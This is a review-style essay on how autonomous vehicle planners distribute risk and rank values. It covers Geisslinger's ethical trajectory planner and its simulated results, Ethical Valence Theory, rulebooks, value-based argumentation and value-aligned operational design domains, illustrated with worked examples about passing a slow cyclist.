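Evans and colleagues accept a good deal of this. They illustrate it with an imaginary coffee machine that dispenses drinks without anyone ordering, and that serves young men but never old women. The machine has no opinion about women, but its behaviour is still discriminatory, and its makers ought to constrain it. They likewise want a vehicle to be a "minimally-harming machine" whose decisions fit what people may reasonably expect, without the machine doing any moral reasoning. They suggest that in normal driving a vehicle can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once, so it needs rules for competing claims mainly in abnormal conditions, such as an unavoidable collision. The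 cyclist case is hard to reconcile with this suggestion, because everyone in it can stay safe and the passenger's interest in saving time still conflicts with obeying the law.

Deliberating in advance also has a drawback, because designers can weigh only what they foresee. A human driver behind a slow bicycle might notice that the cyclist is wobbling with exhaustion, or is waving the car past, and realise that this changes what would be considerate. The software will take account of it only if someone thought to include it. Behind the bicycle there is usually time to ask a remote operator, who can notice such things. In Nyholm and Smids's truck case there is no time to ask, so the car will act without considering anything the designers left out.

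## Simulations of planners that distribute risk among road users

Some engineers have built principles from the philosophical debate into planners and tested them in simulated traffic. These planners mostly deal with the everyday risks of driving rather than the choice of a victim in a crash. Almost every trajectory puts somebody at a little risk, and a car that moves half a metre away from a truck may move half a metre closer to a cyclist. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that tries to share such risks fairly. Like a European Union expert group before it, the paper treats crash dilemmas as an extreme case of this problem. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) explains the planner in more detail and adds further tests.

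### From candidate paths to estimated harm

Ten times a second, the planner generates candidate trajectories for the next two seconds, each with a different combination of shift to the left or right and final speed. For each candidate, it estimates the risk, or expected harm, to its own vehicle and every other road user it has detected.

The planner calculates the probability of a collision from a neural network's predictions of where other road users will go. For each moment, the network predicts a road user's most likely position and a bell-shaped spread of less likely positions around it. The planner then calculates how much of that spread falls within the space its own vehicle would occupy. This calculation leaves out other sources of error, such as inaccurate sensor readings of a cyclist's current position.

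Harm runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the probability that a collision causes a serious injury. Geisslinger and his colleagues estimated it from American crash records. It depends mainly on Δv, the sudden change in speed that a road user undergoes in the collision. For road user A, hit by road user B:

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

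In this formula, m is mass, v is speed, α is the angle of the collision, and the c terms are constants fitted to the crash data, one of which reflects the side of the vehicle that is hit. The square root gives the relative speed of the two road users. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits the back of a bicycle travelling at 5 metres per second, and the bicycle and rider together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by about 4.7 metres per second and the car's by about 0.3. The model also has a separate curve for people without a vehicle body around them, so the same Δv corresponds to more harm for a cyclist than for a driver.

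The model ignores age and gender by design. It also ignores the number of people in a vehicle, which the sensors usually cannot determine, so a car with four occupants counts the same as a car with one.

### Five principles in one planner

The planner applies one of its five principles, a maximum acceptable risk, as a filter. It sorts candidate trajectories into those that are physically impossible, those that lead to a collision, those that exceed the risk limit and those that are valid, and then chooses from the best group available. If every possible trajectory exceeds the limit, the planner chooses by risk alone, ignoring progress and comfort.

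Among valid trajectories, it looks for the lowest total of three costs, for risk, mobility and comfort. The risk cost combines the other four principles:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

Each w is a weight and n is the number of road users. The terms are:

- J_B, for least total risk: the average of everyone's risk, R
- J_E, for equal treatment: the average difference in risk between any two road users
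- J_M, for priority to the worst-off: the greatest harm, H, that anyone could suffer, raised to a power γ
- J_R, for responsibility: the sum of r × R over all road users, where r is each one's share of responsibility, from 0 to just under 1

The responsibility term gives less weight to the risk of people who create danger. The planner works out the area that each road user can reach without breaking traffic law. If a possible collision lies outside a cyclist's area, the cyclist is responsible for avoiding it. If the cyclist's responsibility value, r, were 0.3, the cyclist's risk would count for 70% of its normal value in the total. Heavy vehicles get a small r however well their drivers behave, because they make the road more dangerous. Since r never reaches 1, the planner has no incentive to increase a rule-breaker's risk as a punishment. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that software will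 often miss morally relevant facts, such as whether a pedestrian who runs into the road is careless or is fleeing an attacker.

The principles can lead to different choices even in a simple case. In an invented example, a vehicle has two ways of passing a cyclist. Plan A puts a risk of 0.2 on the passenger and 0.5 on the cyclist, while plan B puts 0.4 on each.

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
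|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 0.7 | 0.8 | A |
| Risk to the worst-off person | 0.5 | 0.4 | B |
| Difference between the two people | 0.3 | 0 | B |

Plan B doubles the passenger's risk to reduce the cyclist's by a fifth. Whether that is fair depends on how much one cares about total risk, which the weights quantify. With equal weights, plan B has the lower cost, about 0.27 against 0.38 (using average risk for the first row, as the planner does). Even if equality gets no weight, plan A has the lower cost only when total risk gets more than two-thirds of the weight.

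In the table, the worst-off person is the one at greatest risk, but the planner's worst-off term ignores probability and depends only on harm. Suppose the cyclist's risk of 0.5 under plan A is a certain harm of 0.5, and the risk of 0.4 under plan B is a 40% chance of a harm of 1. If the passenger's possible harm is no greater than the cyclist's under either plan, the worst-off term now favours plan A.

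Equality has a different weakness. In an example from Geisslinger, one option is certain to do the greatest possible harm to two people. Under the second, one of them has a 10% chance of slight harm and the other has no risk. A planner that considered only equality would choose the first option, because both people face the same risk.

### Results from 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenes for motion-planning research. The scenarios are set in cities and on country roads and motorways in Europe, the United States and China. Some were recorded in real traffic, and researchers designed others to be dangerous. The team weighted the principles equally and compared the planner with a selfish one, which minimises only its own vehicle's risk, and a standard one, which does not account for risk.

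The 100 highest risks for each group of road users were lower with the selfish and ethical planners than with the standard one. The ethical and selfish planners produced similar highest risks to the vehicle, but the ethical planner produced lower risks to others, especially to vulnerable road users such as cyclists and pedestrians, who have no vehicle body to protect them.

Geisslinger later repeated the test with weights from an online survey of 247 people, who on average gave about 53% of the weight to total risk, 35% to the worst-off and 12% to equality. He also tested each principle alone. The table shows the total harm from all simulated collisions, so one point corresponds roughly to one expected serious injury.

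| Planner | Own vehicle | All other road users | Vulnerable road users only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total risk | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three combined | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Most of the improvement comes from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner causes much less harm to other people than the standard one, presumably because avoiding a crash usually protects both sides.

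The combined planner more than halves the harm to vulnerable road users compared with the selfish one, and raises the harm to its own vehicle by 0.51. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the vehicle. But harm to people in other motor vehicles also rises, from 3.16 to 4.23, calculated by subtracting the harm to vulnerable road users from the harm to everyone outside the vehicle. Total harm falls by only 0.33, or a third of a serious injury in 2,000 scenarios, which is too little to show that the combined planner is safer overall. The vehicle's own average risk, as opposed to its highest risks, is about 50% higher under the combined planner. Protecting cyclists may still justify this increase, but passengers would probably want to know about it.

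Used alone, the worst-off principle causes more harm to vulnerable road users than the selfish planner does, even though one might expect it to protect them. A likely reason is that it ignores probability, so the planner may accept a high chance of a slightly less serious injury to avoid a remote chance of a grave one. Adding this principle and equality to least total risk, using the survey's weights, changes little. Harm to vulnerable road users falls by 0.08 and total harm rises by 0.31.

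Limiting the maximum acceptable risk can have a larger effect than changing how risk is shared. In one scenario, a vehicle follows a slow scooter on a country road with trucks coming the other way. Without a limit, the planner overtakes because it gives weight to making progress. With a limit of 10⁻⁷, it stays behind, although it has no rule about overtaking. Across all 2,000 scenarios, adding a limit of 10⁻⁵ to the combined planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. That reduction is about ten times the difference between the combined and selfish planners, and the limit left the distribution of harm largely unchanged.

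A stricter limit is not always safer. At 10⁻⁶, total harm rose again to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this to the other road users in the simulation, which follow fixed paths and so may run into a vehicle that slows down or stops. A planner also has to look far enough ahead for the limit to work. When he shortened the planner's horizon from two seconds to one, it could not properly assess the risk of overtaking before starting to overtake.

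### The objection that the principles conflict

In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner's use of ethics. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), Kirchmair and Paulo object that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these principles may directly conflict in certain scenarios.

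Conflict between the principles is not by itself a good reason to reject the planner. Anyone who cares about both total harm and fairness will sometimes have to give up some of one for the other, and weights are one way to decide how much. Geisslinger uses such conflicts to argue for combining the principles, since each can give an unacceptable answer when used alone. He also measured the distance after two seconds between the trajectories selected under each principle. It was often small, but in some scenarios it averaged more than 15 metres. In those scenarios, the weights may determine whether the vehicle goes ahead or waits.

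The charge about context is harder to answer, and the worst-off principle, which the planner's designers trace to the philosopher John Rawls, is a plausible example. Rawls was concerned with a society's basic institutions, which affect people's prospects over a whole life. He imagined people choosing principles for these institutions without knowing their own place in society or how likely they were to end up in any particular one. Since they have no probabilities, it makes some sense for them to guard against the worst outcome. The planner does have probabilities, however rough, and the person who is worst off in one manoeuvre may be perfectly safe in the next. Rawls's reasons for ignoring probability therefore do not easily apply to traffic.

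Geisslinger's dissertation, submitted a few months after the criticism appeared, contains something close to a reply. He writes that philosophers tend to look for complete and consistent theories, while engineers try to improve on what exists, and he presents the planner as a first suggestion. This is a reasonable answer to someone who demands a perfect theory, but it doesn't explain why one of the planner's terms should ignore probability, especially when a planner that used only that term performed so badly.

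Both sides have since continued this work. In her dissertation, *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, Poszler (2024) proposes another decision model and lists value-laden terms that still need a technical definition. Paulo and Kirchmair argue in a book that the public has to decide whom self-driving cars should save. Hölzer (2025) reviews the book in *Enter Technico*.

### Risk from other people's viewpoints

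Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that the planner calculates everyone's risk from the information available to its own vehicle. Suppose an autonomous vehicle overtakes a slower car through its blind spot and then cuts in. The vehicle's sensors track both cars closely, so the planner may calculate that the manoeuvre is safe. But the other driver has not seen the vehicle coming and may feel in danger or react badly.

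Two people in the same encounter can face different risks, because one can predict the other's movements better or because a collision would injure one of them more. Tolksdorf and colleagues write that the earlier planner accounts for neither difference. They seem wrong about injuries, because the planner's harm formula gives a cyclist and a car very different values. But they are right that the planner does not estimate how well others can predict the vehicle's movements.

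Their planner estimates two risks for each encounter. One is the risk to the vehicle, based on what it knows about the other road user. The other is the risk to that road user, based on the vehicle's estimate of how well they can predict it. The researchers can then choose among three costs:

- egoistic: J_e = (w / N) × Σ γ R(to the vehicle)
- altruistic: J_a = (w / N) × Σ γ R(to the other road user)
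- collective: J_c = (J_e + J_a) / 2

Each sum covers all N other road users and all moments in the next few seconds. The weight w balances risk against keeping to the intended path and speed, and γ determines how much each moment counts.

Under these formulas, plan A would have the lower egoistic cost because it is better for the passenger, and plan B would have the lower altruistic cost because it is better for the cyclist. Plan A would also have the lower collective cost, which adds the two risks together. The collective cost is therefore a version of least total risk, with no extra protection for the worst-off.

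Tolksdorf and colleagues used 683 CommonRoad scenarios, of which 547 were at a T-junction, 71 were at a merge and 65 came from recordings of an American highway. They ran each scenario seven times. The egoistic setting needed one run, while the collective and altruistic settings each needed three, one each for low, moderate and high uncertainty among the other road users about what the vehicle would do.

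The settings produced visibly different driving. In one left turn at the T-junction, the vehicle went ahead of an approaching car under the egoistic setting but stopped and waited under the other two. At the merge, the vehicle under the collective setting took a narrow gap when the other road users could predict it well, and otherwise slowed down and joined behind them, where there was more room. Considering other people's viewpoints can thus make a vehicle more assertive as well as more cautious.

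The collective setting raised the vehicle's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% compared with the egoistic setting, depending on the level of uncertainty, and reduced the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The overall risk cost was equal or lower in the collective setting.

The altruistic setting had the worst overall result. It put the vehicle at much greater risk without consistently protecting others much better than the collective setting did. At the T-junction with high uncertainty, the altruistic vehicle travelled 46 metres on average, compared with 52 for the egoistic one. Its average distance to the nearest other road user was also shorter, at 3.6 metres compared with 4.1.

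These percentages refer to risk cost, the quantity the planner was designed to reduce. The study does not report how many collisions or injuries occurred under each setting, so a 22% lower cost does not necessarily mean 22% fewer injuries. Four-fifths of the scenarios come from one type of junction, and the results may differ on a street full of cyclists.

As in the earlier study, the other road users did not react to the vehicle. The researchers also set the others' uncertainty by hand, using the same level for everyone in a scene, because models that predict how other people see a vehicle are still at an early stage. They varied how uncertain people were, but assumed that people's best guess was always the path the vehicle had planned. This leaves out the greatest danger of a blind spot, which is that a driver who has not noticed the vehicle expects the space to be empty, rather than being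 unsure of the vehicle's path.

### Claims and valences in a crash

Planners that distribute risk weigh small risks all the time, whereas Ethical Valence Theory applies only in dilemmas. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposed the theory for situations in which every available action would breach at least one of three duties: to keep passengers from harm, to keep other road users from harm and to obey traffic rules. A separate planner handles normal driving. The theory would not be used behind the slow bicycle on the narrow road, since waiting there breaches none of these duties. In 2023, Evans, de Moura and others argued in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* that vehicles do not deliberate.

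In the theory proposed by Evans and colleagues, every road user has a claim not to be harmed, and the claim is stronger when the injury would be worse. Each road user also has a valence, a rank based on how acceptable the public would find it to protect that person. The sample ranking puts young pedestrians first, followed by old pedestrians, young passengers, old passengers, adult pedestrians and adult passengers. The theory does not depend on this ranking, and Evans and colleagues recognise that official German guidance rules out distinctions by age. Valences may therefore have to be based on broad categories, such as cyclists and pedestrians, or on vulnerability.

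A moral profile then determines how the vehicle balances its passengers against the people outside. The paper gives two examples:

- Risk-averse altruism minimises expected harm to the road user with the highest valence, as long as the risk to the vehicle's own passengers is not severe. If it is severe under every action, the vehicle protects its passengers.
- Threshold egoism minimises expected harm to the passengers, as long as the risk to anyone with a higher valence is not severe. Otherwise, the vehicle protects the people outside.

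Whether a risk is severe depends on the change in speed, with a limit of 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian and 7.78 for people in a frontal collision. The calculation of expected harm also includes the chance that the vehicle does not end up exactly where intended. Evans and colleagues assume that most manoeuvres have an 80% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of ending in each neighbouring position.

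In their worked example, a vehicle with three passengers has to hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall. The result depends on its speed:

| Speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 metres per second (54 km/h) | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 metres per second (27 km/h) | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, hitting the wall would change the vehicle's speed by 14.2 metres per second, well above the limit. The altruistic profile therefore switches to protecting the passengers and steers into the pedestrian. The egoistic profile switches to the wall because the pedestrian would be severely injured. At half the speed, neither collision exceeds its limit, so the altruistic profile steers into the wall and the egoistic profile steers into the pedestrian.

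Each profile's name describes its behavior when the stakes are fairly low, but that behavior reverses when lives are more clearly in danger. A buyer who chose "altruism" might therefore be shocked by what the vehicle does at 54 km/h. Because the planner uses hard limits, a very small difference in estimated speed can also change who is hit, even though its harm estimates are only approximate.

A rule of least total harm, which Evans and colleagues deliberately avoid, would have a different problem here, because the result depends on how passengers are counted. If each vehicle counts once, the paper's expected harms at the higher speed add up to about 14 for hitting the wall and 17 for hitting the pedestrian, so hitting the wall is better. If every passenger counts separately, the totals are about 39 and 23, so hitting the pedestrian is better. Geisslinger's planner treats each vehicle as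 one road user, but this is also a moral choice, and it gives a person on a full bus much less weight than a person on a bicycle.

The example uses a single imaginary scene in which the vehicle knows exactly where everyone is. It helps show what the profiles imply, but surveys would be needed to find out whether people would accept the results.

### Real roads and the right weights

None of these tests can be used to predict how many people such planners would injure on real roads. Researchers deliberately made many of the scenes in CommonRoad difficult. In a 2023 competition based on the collection, the winning programs solved only 36% of the problems in one phase and 50% in the other. Real traffic is mostly much easier, but it also includes situations that nobody thought to simulate.

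Fixed paths are a more serious problem for a study of fairness. Real drivers brake when a vehicle pulls out, and a cyclist who hears one coming may move over. In the simulation, only the autonomous vehicle can prevent a collision, so Geisslinger and colleagues had to leave the responsibility principle out of their tests. They had included the principle in their planner partly because pedestrians might start stepping in front of autonomous vehicles, knowing the vehicles will stop. A simulation could test this only with a realistic model of how pedestrians would adapt, and that adaptation may take years.

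The scoring also favours planners that use the same assumptions as the test. Geisslinger's planners use a harm formula to choose trajectories, and the study uses the same formula to measure the harm they caused. If the formula underestimates injuries to cyclists, the planner will drive too close to them and the results will not show it. Geisslinger also notes that the prediction model assigns some probability to places where a vehicle could not drive, which makes collisions on the road seem less likely than they are.

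Better data could fix many of these faults, but engineers would still have to choose the weights. In the table of simulated harms, the planner that uses only total risk has the lowest total harm, the one that uses only equality best protects vulnerable road users, and the selfish one best protects its own vehicle. Someone has to decide which of these results matters most before the simulation can be used to pick the best planner.

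The studies also cover how to divide risk in more depth than how much risk a faster trip is worth. Geisslinger found the weights for risk, speed and lane position by experiment, as part of a basic planner, and kept them the same in all his tests. The survey had no questions about them. Yet in the scooter scenario, the value of making progress led the planner to overtake until he added a limit on risk.

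## Formal designs that rank values and hand over hard cases

In a weighted sum, a large enough time saving can outweigh almost anything. That is why Geisslinger's planner overtook the scooter until he limited the risk it could accept. Several research groups have proposed designs that restrict such trade-offs. Some designs rank values so that no gain on a minor value can make up for a loss on a major one. Others have the vehicle recognise cases it should not settle alone and pass them to a person.

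### Duties as constraints, outcomes as costs

Planners already use costs and constraints, and Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, matched each of these tools to a family of moral theories. Consequentialism judges an act by its results, much as a cost function does. Deontology holds that people have duties that good results do not cancel, and a constraint can express such a duty. One of their examples is a cost function that makes a vehicle follow a path smoothly:

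J = C₁ × Σ e(i)² + C₂ × Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e is the vehicle's distance from the desired path at each moment, and δ is the steering angle. A larger C₂ gives gentler steering but lets the vehicle stray further from the path. An engineer could add pedestrian collisions as a third term and weight it a million times more heavily than steering. Gerdes and Thornton advise against this because terms of such different sizes can make the controls erratic, and because a weight, unlike a constraint, doesn't make explicit that no amount of smooth steering justifies a collision.

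Sometimes no trajectory satisfies every constraint, and the vehicle must still do something. The usual remedy is a soft constraint, which holds as long as the vehicle has some way to satisfy all the constraints together. When it has none, the software replaces the constraint with a high cost for breaking it, and the sizes of these costs determine which duty gives way. Gerdes and Thornton suggest an order modelled on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics:

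1. The vehicle should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding that collision would break rule 1.
3. It should not collide with any other object, unless avoiding that collision would break rule 1 or 2.

These rules concern collisions rather than injuries, so the vehicle only has to tell a cyclist from a car, without estimating injuries as Geisslinger's planner does. But it may wreck a car to avoid bruising a pedestrian. Gerdes and Thornton think society might accept such results in return for vehicles that clearly put human life first.

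However, costs can only approximate a ranking of duties. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each metre per second of impact speed adds 1,000 points if the vehicle hits a cyclist and 100 if it hits a car. Hitting a cyclist at 1 metre per second then adds 1,000 points, while hitting a car at 11 metres per second adds 1,100. The vehicle would hit the cyclist, even though rule 1 comes first. Raising the cost of hitting a cyclist makes this less likely but brings back the numerical problem that led to constraints.

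Gerdes and Thornton think traffic law works better as a cost than as a fourth rule. Human drivers roll through stop signs, drive slightly above the speed limit and cross a double yellow line to get round a double-parked car, so they seem to weigh the law against other aims. In a simulation, a vehicle on a two-lane road met an obstacle that blocked its lane. With hard constraints on both lane boundaries, it stopped and stayed there, which enlarged the obstruction for everyone behind. With a low cost on crossing the centre line, as in a passing zone, it went round on the left, though the ban on collisions would have kept it back if a car had been coming. Where poor visibility makes the oncoming lane too dangerous, the vehicle can use the shoulder instead.

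Gerdes has since taken a stricter view of the law, arguing in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* that a vehicle should break a traffic rule only when necessary to avoid a collision. A vehicle may cross the double yellow line to avoid hitting a bicycle, but not just to pass a slow one. Both his earlier and later positions can be expressed mathematically equally well.

The Stanford group has also run controllers of this kind on test vehicles. Thornton's (2018) dissertation, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, presents a speed controller for a crosswalk, the everyday case that Himmelreich recommended to philosophers. The vehicle cannot observe whether a pedestrian intends to cross, so it keeps an estimate of the probability and chooses its acceleration accordingly. Thornton tested the software in real time on an experimental vehicle on a closed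 course. The test shows that a car can do the calculation fast enough, but gives little idea of how pedestrians on a public street would respond.

### Rulebooks

Engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by the parts supplier Aptiv, developed a stricter way to rank duties. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule as a function r that gives every possible outcome a number, zero or higher, for how badly it breaks the rule. An outcome includes the movements of everyone in the scene.

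The vehicle may have to break a rule, so it matters how the rule measures a breach. If a rule for a 45 km/h limit gave 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, slowing down would not reduce the breach once the vehicle had exceeded the limit. If the rule counts the seconds above the limit, slowing down sooner makes the breach smaller. Similarly, a rule against hitting people can measure the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that the vehicle still brakes when it can no longer avoid the collision. The system ranks outcomes from better to worse without forbidding any, so the vehicle can always choose one.

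A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities between them, though it may leave some pairs unranked. It compares two outcomes, x and y, as follows:

x is at least as good as y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

In a rulebook, an outcome that does worse than another on one rule can be preferred only if it does better on a more important rule. Suppose that avoiding collisions ranks above staying on one's own side of a double line, and that a vehicle comes upon an obstacle too late to stop. Swerving across the line does worse on the lower rule but better on the higher one, so the vehicle swerves. If every rule ranks above or below every other, outcomes are compared in the same way that words are alphabetized, on the top rule first and on the next only if they tie.

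### Rules that nobody has ranked

Censi and colleagues illustrate a partial ranking with an obstacle on the road and four possible trajectories. A 1 in the table means that the trajectory breaks the rule.

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Comes too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stay behind | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
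| c: cross the boundary and leave room | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| d: do the same by a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

The rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle first and a short path last. Lane keeping and clearance come between them, with neither ranked above the other. Trajectories b, c and d are all better than a, and c is better than d because it is shorter. The rulebook cannot rank b against c, because b squeezes past the obstacle, which is worse for clearance but better for lane keeping.

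This is different from a tie. If b and c were equally good, b would be better than d, because c is, but the rulebook does not rank b against d either. A partial ranking can therefore record that a question is open, whereas a weighted sum always gives an answer, even if the engineer picked the weights almost at random.

A vehicle has to choose a path quickly, so before it drives, developers have to add priorities until the order is complete. Censi and colleagues tested both orders of lane keeping and clearance in the planner of a Renault Zoe research car that had to pass a stationary vehicle. The planner's path squeezed past within the lane when lane keeping ranked higher, and crossed the lane boundary when clearance did.

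The question of who adds the missing priorities is a political one. Censi and colleagues want national or global regulations, made after public debate, to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability. Manufacturers would fill in the rest. To support this division of labour, they prove that three kinds of change preserve every strict preference already in a rulebook:

- ranking two rules that had no ranking between them
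- merging rules of equal rank into one
- adding a new rule below all the others

A manufacturer that makes only these changes cannot reverse anything the regulator has decided. The regulator could therefore check the changes instead of testing every situation again. However, new values can safely be added only at the bottom of the ranking. If a city learns after a year of service that cyclists are frightened when cars follow them closely, it cannot put their comfort above the passenger's punctuality without reopening the ranking.

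A strict ranking also handles the slow bicycle badly. If the ban on crossing outranks delay, one second over the line counts for more than 20 minutes of waiting. If delay outranks the ban, the vehicle will cross to save one second, as long as the safety rules allow it. The length of the wait makes no difference in either case, although most people would probably think it matters. A designer can give the two rules equal rank and merge them:

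merged rule = a × seconds over the line + b × seconds of delay

The vehicle will now wait for a while and then pass, but someone has to choose the weights a and b. Rulebooks therefore reduce the number of trade-offs that depend on weights but do not eliminate them. In another planning experiment, two merged rules governed a lane change near a junction, and changing the weight on sharp turns changed the planned path.

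The most troubling result came from a test in which the researchers made two oncoming vehicles appear in the planner's picture of the scene, one in each lane, about 12 metres ahead. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed about 12.9 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit at a lower speed. When avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side, which was the harder crash. A company's lawyers might prefer this liability-based ranking, but the people in both vehicles would have good reason to object.

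nuTonomy's own software used about 15 rules for driving in a limited domain. Censi and colleagues estimate that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Fifteen rules form 105 pairs that might need a ranking, and 200 rules form 19,900. Sorting the rules into about a dozen groups, as they propose, reduces the number of pairs between groups to 66, which is few enough for a public debate. Planning tests like theirs confirm that the priorities produce the intended paths. They don't show that such a debate would end in agreement on the 66 pairs.

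### Arguments that depend on a ranking

A designer can use a ranking of values to decide between arguments instead of ranking trajectories. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed drawing arguments as points and attacks between them as arrows. Roughly, a set of arguments is acceptable if its members do not attack one another and the set attacks every argument that attacks a member. In 2002 Trevor Bench-Capon added values, so that an attack fails if its target rests on a higher-ranked value than the attacking argument does.

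*Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (Jeromela, 2019) applies this method to a crash in a tunnel. A drunk driver swerves into the lane of an autonomous car. If the car stays in its lane, its passenger and the drunk driver both die. If it changes lanes, it saves them both but kills a motorcyclist. Seven arguments apply to the choice, each based on either duty or outcomes.

| Argument | Value | Attacked by | If duty ranks first | If outcomes rank first |
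|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The car must never act in a way that kills | Duty | B, C | Stands | Falls |
| B: It must change lanes if fewer people will die | Outcomes | A, F | Falls | Stands |
| C: Staying in lane also kills, because the passenger dies | Duty | D | Falls | Falls |
| D: Letting the passenger die is less bad than killing someone | Duty | E | Stands | Stands |
| E: Cars must protect their passengers, or nobody will buy them | Outcomes | B | Stands | Falls |
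| F: The drunk driver, if saved, may cause another crash | Outcomes | G | Falls | Falls |
| G: Another crash is uncertain, but the motorcyclist's death is not | Outcomes | None | Stands | Stands |

The ranking determines whether the car should change lanes, since A and B swap places, but it makes no difference to C, D, F and G. People who disagree about duty and outcomes could therefore still agree to drop the argument about the drunk driver's next crash.

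The method can also separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values in the cyclist case. Suppose one person argues for passing because the passenger will be late, and another argues against it because the law forbids crossing the line. A third objects that a car may be coming, and a fourth replies that the cameras show an empty lane. The last two arguments both rest on safety, so the reply defeats the objection under any ranking. The disagreement between punctuality and law remains, and it depends on how those two values are ranked.

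But the results also depend on who decides which arguments attack which. Jeromela concedes that duty-based arguments could reasonably attack E and leaves those attacks out to keep the example manageable. If A attacked E, E would be defeated under both rankings. Arguments in this system also have no degrees, so a wait of ten seconds supports passing as strongly as a wait of ten minutes, unless someone writes a separate argument for each. Jeromela worked the tunnel case out on paper and did not connect it to a planner.

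### Value-aligned operational design domains

A single ranking may not suit every trip. In an example from AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), punctuality matters more than saving fuel to a passenger on the way to an important meeting, but the reverse may be true on a leisure trip. The article summarises a proposal by Rakow and colleagues to write priorities among values into the operational design domain, creating what they call a value-aligned operational design domain (VODD).

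Their design starts from a formal definition of conflict. Each agent has prioritized goals, a set of possible actions, and beliefs that may be wrong. An agent is in conflict when, given its beliefs, no strategy clearly achieves its goals better than the others. Behind the slow bicycle, waiting is best for legality and passing is best for punctuality, so neither is clearly better. If the vehicle detects an oncoming truck, passing is no longer a serious option, and the conflict disappears until the truck has gone by.

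The definition suggests three ways to remove a conflict. Rakow and colleagues imagine a prototype that aims to save time and to avoid making cyclists uncomfortable, but cannot detect their discomfort. It passes them closely without noticing the conflict. Its designers could change its beliefs by teaching it to recognise signs of discomfort, its actions by disabling close passes, or its goals by giving less priority to travel time. Disabling close passes is probably the safest choice, since it works even when the vehicle misreads the cyclist.

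To find such cases before vehicles are in service, developers would build a simple model of how the vehicle and other people interact, and search it for situations in which values clash. They would then show these situations to the people affected and revise the model. Cyclists might point out that splashed water or noise bothers them as much as how close the vehicle comes. After deployment, complaints would also help developers find such cases, provided the vehicle had recorded the relevant details, such as puddles as well as distance and speed.

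A VODD has two parts. The first is a scope of autonomy, which lists the goals that the vehicle may sacrifice on its own authority and ranks them as far as possible. Goals on the same level count as incomparable, and user feedback may later refine their order. The second is a domain, which consists of three kinds of condition:

- Entry conditions must hold before the vehicle may start using this set of priorities.
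- Invariant conditions must hold for as long as it uses them.
- Exit conditions end its authority and name whoever takes over the decision.

Each condition has a required level of confidence because the vehicle can only estimate whether the condition holds. When the vehicle leaves one VODD, it may enter another with different priorities or pass control to a driver, a remote operator or some other authority.

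What counts as respecting a ranking over time remains unclear. Rakow and colleagues suggest that a vehicle might put the environment before efficiency for more than half of the distance it travels. A quota suits emissions because the total is what matters. It would protect cyclists poorly, because passing one cyclist safely does not help another whom the vehicle has passed dangerously.

### A motorway example

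In the worked example, a vehicle on a motorway may choose for itself among lower emissions, a shorter trip and smoother traffic, which the VODD treats as incomparable. It may enter this mode only if it does not plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds. While in the mode, it must be in normal traffic, heading for its destination and not planning to leave the motorway within 30 seconds. The 30-second difference, which is one kilometre at 120 km/h, presumably stops the vehicle from switching in and out of the mode near an exit.

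The driver has agreed to a trip up to 20% longer than planned. If the vehicle predicts with 85% confidence that it will exceed this limit, it asks the driver what to do. If it predicts with 70% confidence that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it transfers control.

Suppose the trip should take 60 minutes, so the limit is 72 minutes. The vehicle may slow down to save energy, or let a truck finish overtaking, as long as it predicts that it will arrive within the limit. If a queue ahead raises the estimated probability of exceeding the limit to 80%, the vehicle still decides for itself, but once the probability reaches 85%, it has to ask.

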